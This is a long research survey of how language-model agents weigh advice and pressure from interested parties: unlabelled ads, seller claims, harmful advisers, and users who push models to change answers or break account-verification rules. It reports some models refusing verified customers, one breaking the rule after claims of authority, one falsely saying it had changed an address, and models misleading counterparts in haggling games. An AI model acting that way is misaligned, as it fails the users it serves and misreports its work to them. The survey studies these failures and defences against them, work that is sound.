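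Agents may rarely see a sponsored label anyway. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined servers that supply agents with tools and search results through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In November 2026 they found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected from these servers' results, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name. About two-thirds of the links also hid their destination. These figures exclude servers that require a login, so advertising could be more common overall. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, in which agents penalised sponsored items less when the prompt said the agents were working for a booking platform.

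A product description needs no label to be motivated testimony, since the seller normally writes it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims are worth. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. These are the price increases that GPT-4o accepted for headphones:

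| Sentence in the description | Price increase |
|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the best-seller claim was worth about $17. GPT-4o also took the experts' relevance into account. The sentence about audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, whereas a recommendation from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. But GPT-4o still gave a lot of weight to a claim that any seller would like to make.

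This does not show that GPT-4o was gullible. Buecheler and colleagues treated the claims as true, and a product that experts do recommend is probably better. The experiment had no condition in which an independent source made the same claim, so it cannot show how much GPT-4o discounted the seller's word. The size of the price increase also depends on how sensitive a model is to price. Claude Sonnet accepted an increase of only 1.6% for the experts' recommendation. Buecheler and colleagues attribute this to price sensitivity, because the model still preferred the recommended product when the prices were equal.

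### Sellers who talk back

In other studies the agent deals with an interested party directly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In some games, one side knew both the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest, while the other knew only its own limit. GPT-5.2 scored the conversations for the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity, each from 0 to 4.

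The five models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were about equally dishonest, with honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one game, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed side scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. But a model can sound credulous without losing money, since the uninformed side still got between 58% and 70% of the gain from the deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made ambitious demands and the informed side gave way.

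Sometimes models avoid exploitation by refusing to deal. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models playing customers decided whether to visit an expert who could profit by selling them an inadequate treatment. Without rules protecting customers, they never went, except when the prompt gave the models a preference for efficiency. When prices revealed which experts had a reason to cheat, the customers did not draw the conclusions that economic theory predicts. Their behavior is closer to general distrust than to vigilance. When a rule made experts liable for inadequate treatment, all the customers visited.

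An interested party can also influence a choice without making any claims. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shopping assistant that questions the customer before a language model picks a product. Across 40 cases, the model picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after a one-sided question designed to favour the sponsor. The one-sided question left the customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. To account for this, the rational vigilance model would have to treat the choice of question as a motivated act, much like the choice of which stick to show a judge.

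### An adviser who helps or misleads

All of these studies are about commerce. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky, Collins and Allen tested six models from 2026 on a wider range of tasks, with an adviser who was either helpful or harmful. The agent had to find a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which were scams or carried viruses, choose the best of four second-hand listings, one of which was a scam, or choose which of four proposed changes would safely fix a program.

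GPT-5 acted as the adviser. It had the right answer and wrote a sentence or two of advice at every step, either to guide the agent to that answer or to steer it away. The agent was told only that the advice came from an external adviser. In one task, the agent had to choose between four 1969 Chevrolet Camaros. The helpful adviser warned that one car was suspiciously cheap, while the harmful adviser praised the same car for costing half as much as the others.

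| Average success rate of the six models | Number of tasks | No adviser | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Choosing a listing | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Choosing a code change | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average of the three | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Harmful advice cut success by about 41 percentage points, and helpful advice added about 20. The drop from harmful advice ranged from 28 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

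Being good at the tasks did not clearly protect a model from harmful advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, success without an adviser correlated only 0.28 with success under harmful advice. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Advice from an unknown adviser can make an agent more confident in an option without making that option the best choice. Suppose helpful and harmful advisers are equally common and both know the answer. Before hearing any advice, the agent gives option A a 70% chance of being right and options B, C and D 10% each. The adviser then recommends B. If B is right, only a helpful adviser would recommend it, so the probability of this advice is 0.5. If A is right, only a harmful adviser would recommend B, and it would be picking at random from three wrong options, so the probability is 0.5/3, or about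 0.17. The agent's belief in B should rise from 10% to 25%, but A is still the best choice at 58%.

On these assumptions, an agent that is more than 50% sure of its own answer should keep it. The six models were right 71% of the time without advice. If half of their advisers had been harmful, they would have been right only 61% of the time, so they would have done better to ignore the advice.

### Judging the advice and acting on it

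Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (works completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for harmful advice and +0.54 for helpful advice, and every model rated the helpful adviser's suggestions higher on average. They conclude that the models can evaluate advice but are too trusting to do so. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found models that identified the more reliable source but then did not use its record.

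The conclusion is plausible, but averages can hide many individual mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful suggestions an average of only −0.17, so it probably rated quite a few of them as harmless or even good. Asking for a value may also improve a model's judgment by making it consider the action. Even so, the models must have had some knowledge they were not using, and the researchers designed a remedy to make them use it.

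Their "vigilance harness" is a program that asks the same model three questions in separate conversations. In the first, the model reads the advice and identifies the action that the adviser wants. In the second, it gives that action a value v from −1 to 1. In the third, it chooses its own action. Only the first conversation includes the advice, so the model judges the options without reading the persuasive wording.

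The harness then updates its trust in the adviser, written here as t. The paper uses the symbol λ, but t is an estimate of how useful the adviser is, not of the adviser's benevolence. The harness turns the value into two likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule:

Likelihood if the adviser is benevolent = (1 + v)/2

Likelihood if the adviser is malicious = (1 − v)/2

P(benevolent | v) = t(1 + v) / [t(1 + v) + (1 − t)(1 − v)]

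It moves only part of the way to this answer, by an amount that depends on how extreme the value is and on a setting α:

New trust = t + α × |v| × [P(benevolent | v) − t]

Suppose t is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the model gives the advised action a value of −0.5. The likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.75, so Bayes' rule gives a 25% chance that the adviser is benevolent. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375.

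Finally, the harness takes the action with the higher score. The score for the model's own choice is τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without help, and the score for the advised action is the new trust. If τ is 0.7, the agent in this example keeps its own choice.

### What the remedy gains and costs

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a warning in the prompt that the recommendation could "either be helpful or manipulative" and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. Under harmful advice, the harness raised success by 36 points and the warning by 18. The warning raised success on code changes by less than one point. Under helpful advice, the harness lowered success by 17 points and the warning by 16.

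If half the advisers were harmful, agents with the harness would succeed about 70% of the time and agents with the warning 62%. The harness therefore nearly restores the 71% that the models achieved with no adviser, but it doesn't make advice from unknown sources beneficial. If more than about two-thirds of advisers were helpful, the models would do better without protection.

Much of the cost comes from the choice of τ. The listings and code changes involve a single decision, so trust starts at 0.5 and changes only once. With α at 0.5, it ends up at 0.5 + v²/4 if the value is positive and 0.5 − v²/4 if it is negative, which is always between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent with a τ of 0.2 will therefore always follow the advice, and one with a τ of 0.8 never will. The published results for these two types of task fit this calculation:

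| Setting | What the rule amounts to | Success, harmful adviser | Success, helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | | 31% | 95% |
| τ = 0.2 | Always follow | 0% | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | Follow if the value is above zero | 57% | 97% |
| τ = 0.8 | Never follow | 67% | 69% |
| τ = the model's own success rate | Follow only if the value is high | 65% | 78% |

Robinson and colleagues used the last setting and report that the harness works best when τ matches the model's real ability. For single decisions, a τ of 0.5 looks like a better compromise, since it gave large gains under harmful advice and no loss under helpful advice. It did badly in the download task, where agents with a helpful adviser succeeded only 33% of the time. The models gave even the right links an average value of just 0.05, perhaps because every website in the task looked dangerous. With values that low, the harness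 had little basis for relying on an honest adviser.

The harness has no information about the adviser's incentives. Like the listeners in the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson, it assigns less trust to an adviser for disagreeing with the model, even when the adviser is right. It also cannot distinguish a malicious adviser from a mistaken one.

In a supplementary test, the models solved ten puzzles from the game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They were worse at recognising bad moves there, and the warning protected them from harmful advice better than the harness did.

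All these figures come from 24 main tasks. Only four were download tasks, so Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to 0% under harmful advice is a difference of three tasks. The number is small because the researchers collected the websites by hand from real malware and scams. The adviser was also unusually well equipped to mislead, because it always knew the right answer and could argue against it specifically, while a dishonest seller or a forum user would often know less.

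## Tests under pressure from users: correction or manipulation

A user who disagrees with a language model can be an interested speaker too. They may want to be told they were right, or to get into somebody else's account. They may also be right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Researchers have often measured it by challenging a model's correct answers and counting how many it abandons.

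A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this count, but nobody could correct it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) report a real case in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, although the pressure came from six simulated peers and not from a user. When all six gave the same wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18% of its correct answers, compared with 96% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma looks far more vigilant by that measure, but it also corrected only 5% of its mistakes when the peers were right, compared with 98% for Qwen.

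### Separating judgment from readiness to yield

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when users challenge them, both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. It combines the two results using signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. The hit rate, H, is how often the model concedes when the user is right, and the false alarm rate, F, is how often it concedes when the user is wrong.

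The theory assumes that the model has some degree of conviction that the user is right, and yields when this passes a threshold. Conviction varies from one challenge to the next along a bell curve, which has a higher average when the user is right. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

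d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. A negative c means that the model yields easily. Here are two invented models:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 + 0.99 = 0.99 | −½ (0 − 0.99) = 0.50 |

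Model A gives up almost four times as many correct answers as Model B because it yields to users more readily. The two are about equally good at telling a correction from a mistake.

Which of them you would prefer depends on the users. If 80% of challenges are right, Model A ends up with the right answer 80% of the time and Model B 57%. If only 20% are right, the figures are 50% and 77%. In general, if q is the share of challenges that are right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best bias is:

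c = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′

With a d′ of 1, this is −1.39 when q is 0.8 and 1.39 when q is 0.2. The formula applies Bayes' rule, with q as the prior probability that a user who disagrees is right. A higher d′ is better whatever the users are like, but the correct value of c depends on q.

### Seven models under graded pressure

Basta and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral on questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, and the researchers kept only questions on which all four answers agreed. They used up to 150 questions that a model had got right and 150 that it had got wrong.

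A simulated user then pushed for a different answer by disagreeing, claiming expertise, citing a textbook or repeating the same sentence up to five times. The first three kinds of pressure grew stronger over three turns. For example, a user might first claim to work in the field and eventually claim to be one of its recognised authorities. The user never gave an argument or said what was in the textbook. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check.

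The table shows how often each model yielded to plain disagreement and to a citation. The disagreement figures include versions in which the user also stated an occupation.

| Model | Disagreement: user wrong / right | d′ | c | Citation: user wrong / right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
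| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | – | 96% / 98% | – | – |

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Llama yielded so often that its d′ estimate is unreliable, but it changed just 4% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to double-check.

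Under the formula for the best bias, DeepSeek's bias under plain disagreement would be ideal if about 58% of challenges were right, and GPT-6 Luna's if about 18% were. DeepSeek had been right on 88% of the questions it answered consistently, so this much deference would make sense only if users objected mostly to its mistakes.

When users cited textbooks, five of the seven models became more likely to yield, and DeepSeek and the three Ministral models became worse at telling whether the user was right. These four did worse even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave an extra clue to any model that recognised the real ones.

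The greater readiness to yield is harder to fault. If users who cite a standard textbook are right more often than those who don't, a Bayesian listener should yield to them more readily. Basta and colleagues instead assume that a vigilant model would ignore any claim it can't check, because anyone can make such a claim.

Stronger wording made little difference. Only Ministral 3 14B gave in reliably more often to more forceful statements, and the GPT-6 models gave in to them less often. In almost every condition, a model was most likely to give in at the first challenge.

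All the values of d′ have a limitation, because the hits and false alarms come from different questions. A model is probably less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so it might yield on those because of low confidence, without recognising a valid correction. Low confidence is a good reason to yield, and the models had little other evidence, since the user offered no argument. But yielding for this reason makes d′ a measure of useful behaviour more than of how well a model assesses what the user said.

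### Pressure to break a rule

In Basta and colleagues' second study, models could check whether a request was allowed. Each model acted as a customer-support agent, and a customer asked it to change the email address on an account. Company policy allowed this only if a system note reported a valid verification code. The customer then applied pressure much as before, or claimed that other people agreed with them.

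Five of the models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each. One of them was Llama, which had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers in the first study. All five acted on at least 98% of verified requests, so they weren't refusing every request.

The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 unverified conversations, even in scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure, and 45 of those 58 followed a claim of authority. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the verified customers and told another 20% that it had changed the address when it hadn't.

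Basta and colleagues conclude that giving in on answers does not predict breaking rules. This is right for these models, but the rule-following task was much easier. Its prompt specified that the system note was authoritative, whereas a hard physics question comes with no guidance about which evidence to trust. All the scenarios also involved the same kind of request, and pressure might have been more effective with a policy that required more interpretation.

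### Telling a model to demand evidence

An obvious remedy is to tell models not to yield without a good reason. Basta and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before a conversation. It told the model to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer but not to change it, and to change it only for an argument that held up. They compared this with a plain prompt and with a one-sentence warning against simply agreeing with the user. These are the results when the user claimed authority:

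| Model | Prompt | Yields: user wrong / right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Plain | 7% / 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| | Warning | 4% / 49% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
| | Demand evidence | 1% / 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 97% / 99% | – | – |
| | Warning | 79% / 97% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| | Demand evidence | 11% / 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Plain | 62% / 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
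| | Warning | 65% / 85% | 0.62 | −0.70 |
| | Demand evidence | 78% / 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

With the instruction, the rate at which Llama gave up correct answers fell from 97% to 11%, but that drop alone overstates the benefit because Llama also stopped accepting most valid corrections. Its d′ was about the same as with the one-sentence warning, and the two prompts differed almost entirely in bias. Across all the kinds of pressure, the instruction reliably improved discrimination only for Llama, and it beat the warning only when the user cited a textbook.

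The instruction told models to accept sound arguments and ask users for their reasons, but the simulated user never offered an argument or answered a question. The instruction therefore had little chance to do better in this experiment. A test with users who could explain themselves would be fairer and might show a real gain in discrimination.

A similar pattern appears when models decide whether to refuse unsafe requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Across 13 models, the type of system prompt accounted for 29% of the variance in bias that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variance in d′. Prompts that told models to answer only when the evidence supported it led to a slightly lower d′ than prompts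 that told them to answer directly (2.25 against 2.46).

### Giving the user's word too much weight

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that sycophantic models treat a user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight. In experiments with four recent models, a user's mistaken belief had about the same effect whether the user would see the answer or only an independent grader would. A common alternative explanation is that models seek the user's approval, which training on human ratings could encourage. If that were the main cause, the effect should have depended on who would see the answer.

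They also compared unsupported users with sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as experts and textbooks. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from unsupported users 21% of the time and from trustworthy sources 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also hardly distinguished trustworthy sources from unsupported users. It may simply have been more confident in its own answers. Prompts that warned models only about users also made the models less willing to learn from trustworthy sources.

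To say that a model gives a belief too much weight, you need to know how much weight the belief deserves. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) derive this standard from the model's own answers. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, how likely some piece of evidence would be if X were true and if X were false, and how likely X is given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers determine what the fourth should be. They then repeat the fourth question, adding either that a named third party believes X or that the user does.

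Suppose a model assigns X a 40% probability, and assigns the evidence a 60% probability of appearing if X is true and 30% if X is false. After seeing the evidence, it should give X a probability of 57%. If its estimate is 65% and rises to 75% after the user expresses a belief in X, its error grows from 8 points to 18. If the estimate instead rises from 45% to 55%, the error shrinks from 12 points to 2, but only because sycophancy happens to offset the model's excessive caution. In GPT-4o-mini, the user's belief raised the typical error by about 10 points when the estimate was already too high and lowered it by about 10 when the estimate was too low, so the overall change was close to zero.

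Atwell and colleagues measure how much more a user's belief shifts a model's estimate than a third party's belief does, in log odds. The difference was 1.16 for Llama 3.2-1B, enough to move an estimate of 50% to 76%, and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move it to 52%. Training Llama 3.2-1B on its own most consistent estimates cut the difference to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's belief rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had learned to treat users and third parties alike without learning to ignore unsupported opinions.

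The standard in *BASIL* also has a gap, because it treats the user's opinion as worthless. The 57% in the example takes the evidence into account but not that opinion. Sometimes the opinion will be worthless, but a user who knows the people in a dispute may have good reason to expect a particular outcome.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoid this problem by stating how reliable the adviser is, although their adviser is another language model, not the user. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each. They then told it which answer the adviser had chosen and how often the adviser was right.

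On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. For example, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. Even when the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if it had been less than 77% confident.

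Those figures come from trials in which Gemma couldn't see its first answer. When it could, it changed its mind in 39% of trials with opposing advice, instead of 85%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that it still gave opposing advice twice the proper weight, but that a bias towards its earlier choice hid much of the effect. A model that seems stubborn can therefore still give opposing advice too much weight.

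*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses questions on which the user's opinion should have almost no influence on the model's answer. It tests 349 claims about the wider world, such as the claim that social media makes teenagers anxious, and excludes prompts that contain new evidence. Other language models judge how much confidence in the claim the user's message and the model's reply each express. The score is 100 times the slope when the reply's confidence is regressed on the user's, with both measured in log-odds.

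A score of 0 means the user's attitude has no effect on the reply. At a score of 28, a rise in the user's apparent confidence from 20% to 80% might raise the confidence in the reply from 40% to 59%. Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

The ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. Botas and colleagues had two language models write the prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's. That difference is large, given that the leading models' scores span 28 points.

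A chatbot that panders to its users can mislead even those who reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) model a Bayesian user who treats a chatbot's replies as impartial evidence, although the chatbot selected them to fit what the user already believes.

### Beliefs that arrive as premises

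Every model in the Pander Score study deferred more when the user gave it a task than when the user discussed the claim. Scores for the leading models rose to between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5's score rose from about 0 to 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user, so the higher scores don't just reflect harmless cooperation.

In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky offer an explanation for why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, and it fits this result. In normal conversation, people accommodate each other by accepting what the speaker takes for granted. If a colleague says they have to pick up their sister from the airport, you accept that they have a sister without asking for proof. Vigilance should stop you from doing this when the assumption is false or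 dangerous.

Suppose a user asks for a week of meals to go with a juice fast they say is curing their cancer. They haven't asked whether juice cures cancer, and a model that writes the menu accepts the belief without evaluating it. The model might have firmly said no if the user had asked directly. Its estimate of whether juice works may not have changed, so a test like *BASIL*, which measures the probability the model states, could miss the failure.

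## What agreement with a rational model can and cannot show

GPT-4o's ratings of cards, houses and drugs had a correlation of 0.91 with the predictions of the rational vigilance model. This does not show that GPT-4o reasons about why people give advice. Wu and colleagues mostly make a weaker claim, that language models have "a basic sensitivity to the motivations of others". But they also suggest that the computations underlying vigilance are not unique to human minds, which is a claim about how the models reach their answers. A language model could match the predictions closely while misjudging speakers' motives, or while following a rule that ignores those motives.

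### Consistency with a model's own opinions

Wu and colleagues use the language model's own trust and incentive scores to work out what a rational listener would conclude. Suppose a model rates a stranger with a bonus of 1 as caring about your interests as much as their own (a λ of 0.5), when 0.2 would be more accurate. In the two-card example, the test would treat 66% confidence in the card as the right answer, because that is what a rational listener would conclude with a λ of 0.5, even though a listener using 0.2 should be only 52% confident.

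This design is reasonable because nobody knows how much an imaginary neighbour cares about you, so there is no correct λ to compare with, and people who have known different neighbours can rationally disagree. Wu and colleagues also have an indirect check on GPT-4o's opinions. Predictions based on its scores correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings, which would be unlikely if GPT-4o rated strangers as more trustworthy than partners. But this check would miss a model that rated everybody too favourably, as long as it ranked them in the usual order.

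Some language models do seem to rate people's motives more favourably than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models a story that Brotzeller and colleagues had used in an experiment on people. (The two Wus are different researchers.) In the story, a doctor named Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model then rates 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, three each about duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm others. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, answer as 200 simulated respondents for each ending, and compared its ratings with those of 867 people.

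The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a motive from a model's internal activity, on short texts that stated a motive outright. They could then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one.

| Motive | Gemma's rating minus people's, in points | Internal reading | Stated rating |
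|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of report, and for the wish to harm they also cover silence. The last two columns are for a report to the compliance office. Gemma attributed more virtue and less malice to the whistleblower than people did. Its ratings for self-interest and the wish to harm matched the internal readings to within the margin of error, so there is no sign that its internal view of these motives was more negative. Its ratings for duty and concern for others were well above what the probes found. Four Claude models also rated the whistleblower as more concerned for others, less selfish and less hostile than people did, but Wu and Shi had no access to these models' internal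 activity.

Dr Bauer is fictional, so there are no true motives to check people's ratings against, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Gemma's ratings were not uniformly kind, since they were lower than people's on all four motives when Dr Bauer kept quiet.

The bias may also be weaker in the vignettes about cards and drugs, because they mention the bonus. In a similar story about an insurance company, Wu and Shi had Gemma complete a sentence about why an employee had acted. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. So a model may infer motives sensibly when the prompt supplies a reason for suspicion, but still infer overly benign motives when it doesn't.

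The gap between ratings and internal readings is another difficulty. A trust score measures how a speaker weighs your interests against their own, which is close to concern for others in the whistleblower study. If a model's stated trust is higher than the trust that affects its rating of a card, the rational prediction is calculated from the wrong trust value. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens with advice.

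### The right order and the wrong amount

Suppose the rational predictions for three offers are 20, 40 and 60, and a language model answers 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is exactly 1, although the answers are too high by 40, 30 and 20 points and rise only half as fast as the rational predictions. Someone who buys anything rated above 50 would buy one of the three offers based on the rational predictions, but all three based on the language model's answers. Other statistics detect these differences, such as Lin's concordance coefficient, which drops when two sets of numbers differ in their average or spread and is only 0.22 here.

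Using correlation is defensible because no rating on the language models' scale corresponds to a probability of 40%, so there is no correct level to compare with. But for the same reason, the vignette test can't show whether a model trusts speakers too much, which is what you would most want to know before letting it shop for you.

Other researchers have chosen tasks in which they can measure how much weight a model gives each signal. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) compares the weights that language models give to private and public signals with the rational weights. In a legal task with a lot of uncertainty, the models gave public signals too much weight. In an investment task with less uncertainty, they gave every signal too little, with weights of 0.85 for private signals and about 0.71 for public ones. A model could make either mistake and still rank the options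 correctly.

### A subtraction would pass too

In the vignettes that Wu and colleagues used, the speaker's reward is unrelated to the listener's. The linear heuristic fits people's ratings in those vignettes about as well as the Bayesian model does. A language model could therefore do well on the test by lowering its trust in the speaker in proportion to the bonus.

In the two-card example, a simple rule can closely track the rational predictions without including anything about how a speaker chooses what to say. Take four speakers with a λ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four bonuses spaced evenly from 0 to 1, with β_S at 4. Subtracting the bonus from λ gives 16 scores, one for each pair of speaker and bonus, which have a correlation of 0.79 with the rational predictions. Giving λ four times as much weight as the bonus raises the correlation to 0.98, which is higher than GPT-4o's 0.91.

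The rule misses the interaction between benevolence and incentive. Wu and colleagues could look for this interaction in the ratings they already have, but they report only correlations. They suggest comparing heuristics with rational models in future work.

The vignettes with a shared bonus, which distinguished between the two accounts in people, would be a better test. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the same test on language models. It would require little more than changing a few sentences in each prompt, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* links to its materials, data and code.

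The nearest evidence comes from the circle game, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the other player's number when the two players shared the winnings. The models were therefore sensitive to whether the players' interests coincided. But a rule such as "trust partners more than rivals" would have the same effect, and two pay schemes are too few to tell whether trust rises steadily as more of the reward is shared.

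The procedure matters even when the answers are good, because commissions don't always work against the buyer. Companies often reward both sides of a referral, and an assistant that treated a shared bonus like a bribe would steer buyers away from good offers.

### Sixteen speakers and three adjustable numbers

Wu and colleagues do not list the values they used for the rational model's three adjustable parameters. If they refitted the parameters for each language model, they held each one to a slightly different standard. One way to limit the influence of such fitting is to test the rational model on judgments left out of the fitting, where extra flexibility doesn't help much. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, fitted a Bayesian model of cause and effect, with three or four parameters, to judgments by people and by language models. She left out one judgment at a time,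 fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing one. The predictions explained 94% of the variance for people and up to 99% for the best language models. For the vignettes, researchers could fit the parameters to the ratings of cards and houses and then predict the ratings of drugs.

The number of speakers is also small. With 16 data points, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.97. Wu and colleagues averaged over three scenarios and several prompts, which makes the overall figure steadier, but they do not say whether they also averaged GPT-4o's 80 runs of each prompt before calculating each correlation. If they did, the result describes GPT-4o's average answer, but a user sees the answer from a single run. The rational model correlated much less strongly with one person's ratings than with people's average ratings.

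The vignettes might also have been in a language model's training data. This is unlikely to explain much of the 2025 results, because all ten systems came out before the July 2025 preprint. The credit-card story had appeared in 2024, but exposure to it would not be enough for a high score, since the predictions depend on each model's own trust scores. The problem is bigger for anyone who repeats the test now, because the full prompts are in an appendix next to an explanation of what a vigilant reader should do with them. A new study would therefore need new scenarios.

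### The ideal listener or people

Even a perfect measure of agreement with the rational model would not show whether that model is the right standard. The four large non-reasoning models all agreed more closely with people than with the rational predictions, by margins ranging from 0.03 for GPT-4o to 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the rational model is right, the extra agreement with people may consist of shared mistakes. Wu and colleagues say, however, that human patterns of inference may often be the better target for a model that acts on someone's behalf.

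People make expensive mistakes, though. They lost money estimating the value of coin jars after reading about the adviser's conflict of interest, and small investors took analysts' "hold" recommendations literally. You would not want an agent to copy these mistakes just because you would have made them yourself.

But people know things that the rational model leaves out. In the 2024 pilot, participants suspected that a card was worse than its rivals when a stranger recommended it for a bonus. In the two-card example, a listener who thinks the bonus is unrelated to quality should end up at 52%, but one who thinks companies pay most to promote their worst cards could reasonably end up at 21%. Without knowing which assumption is true of credit cards, you can't say whether the people or the prediction was wrong.

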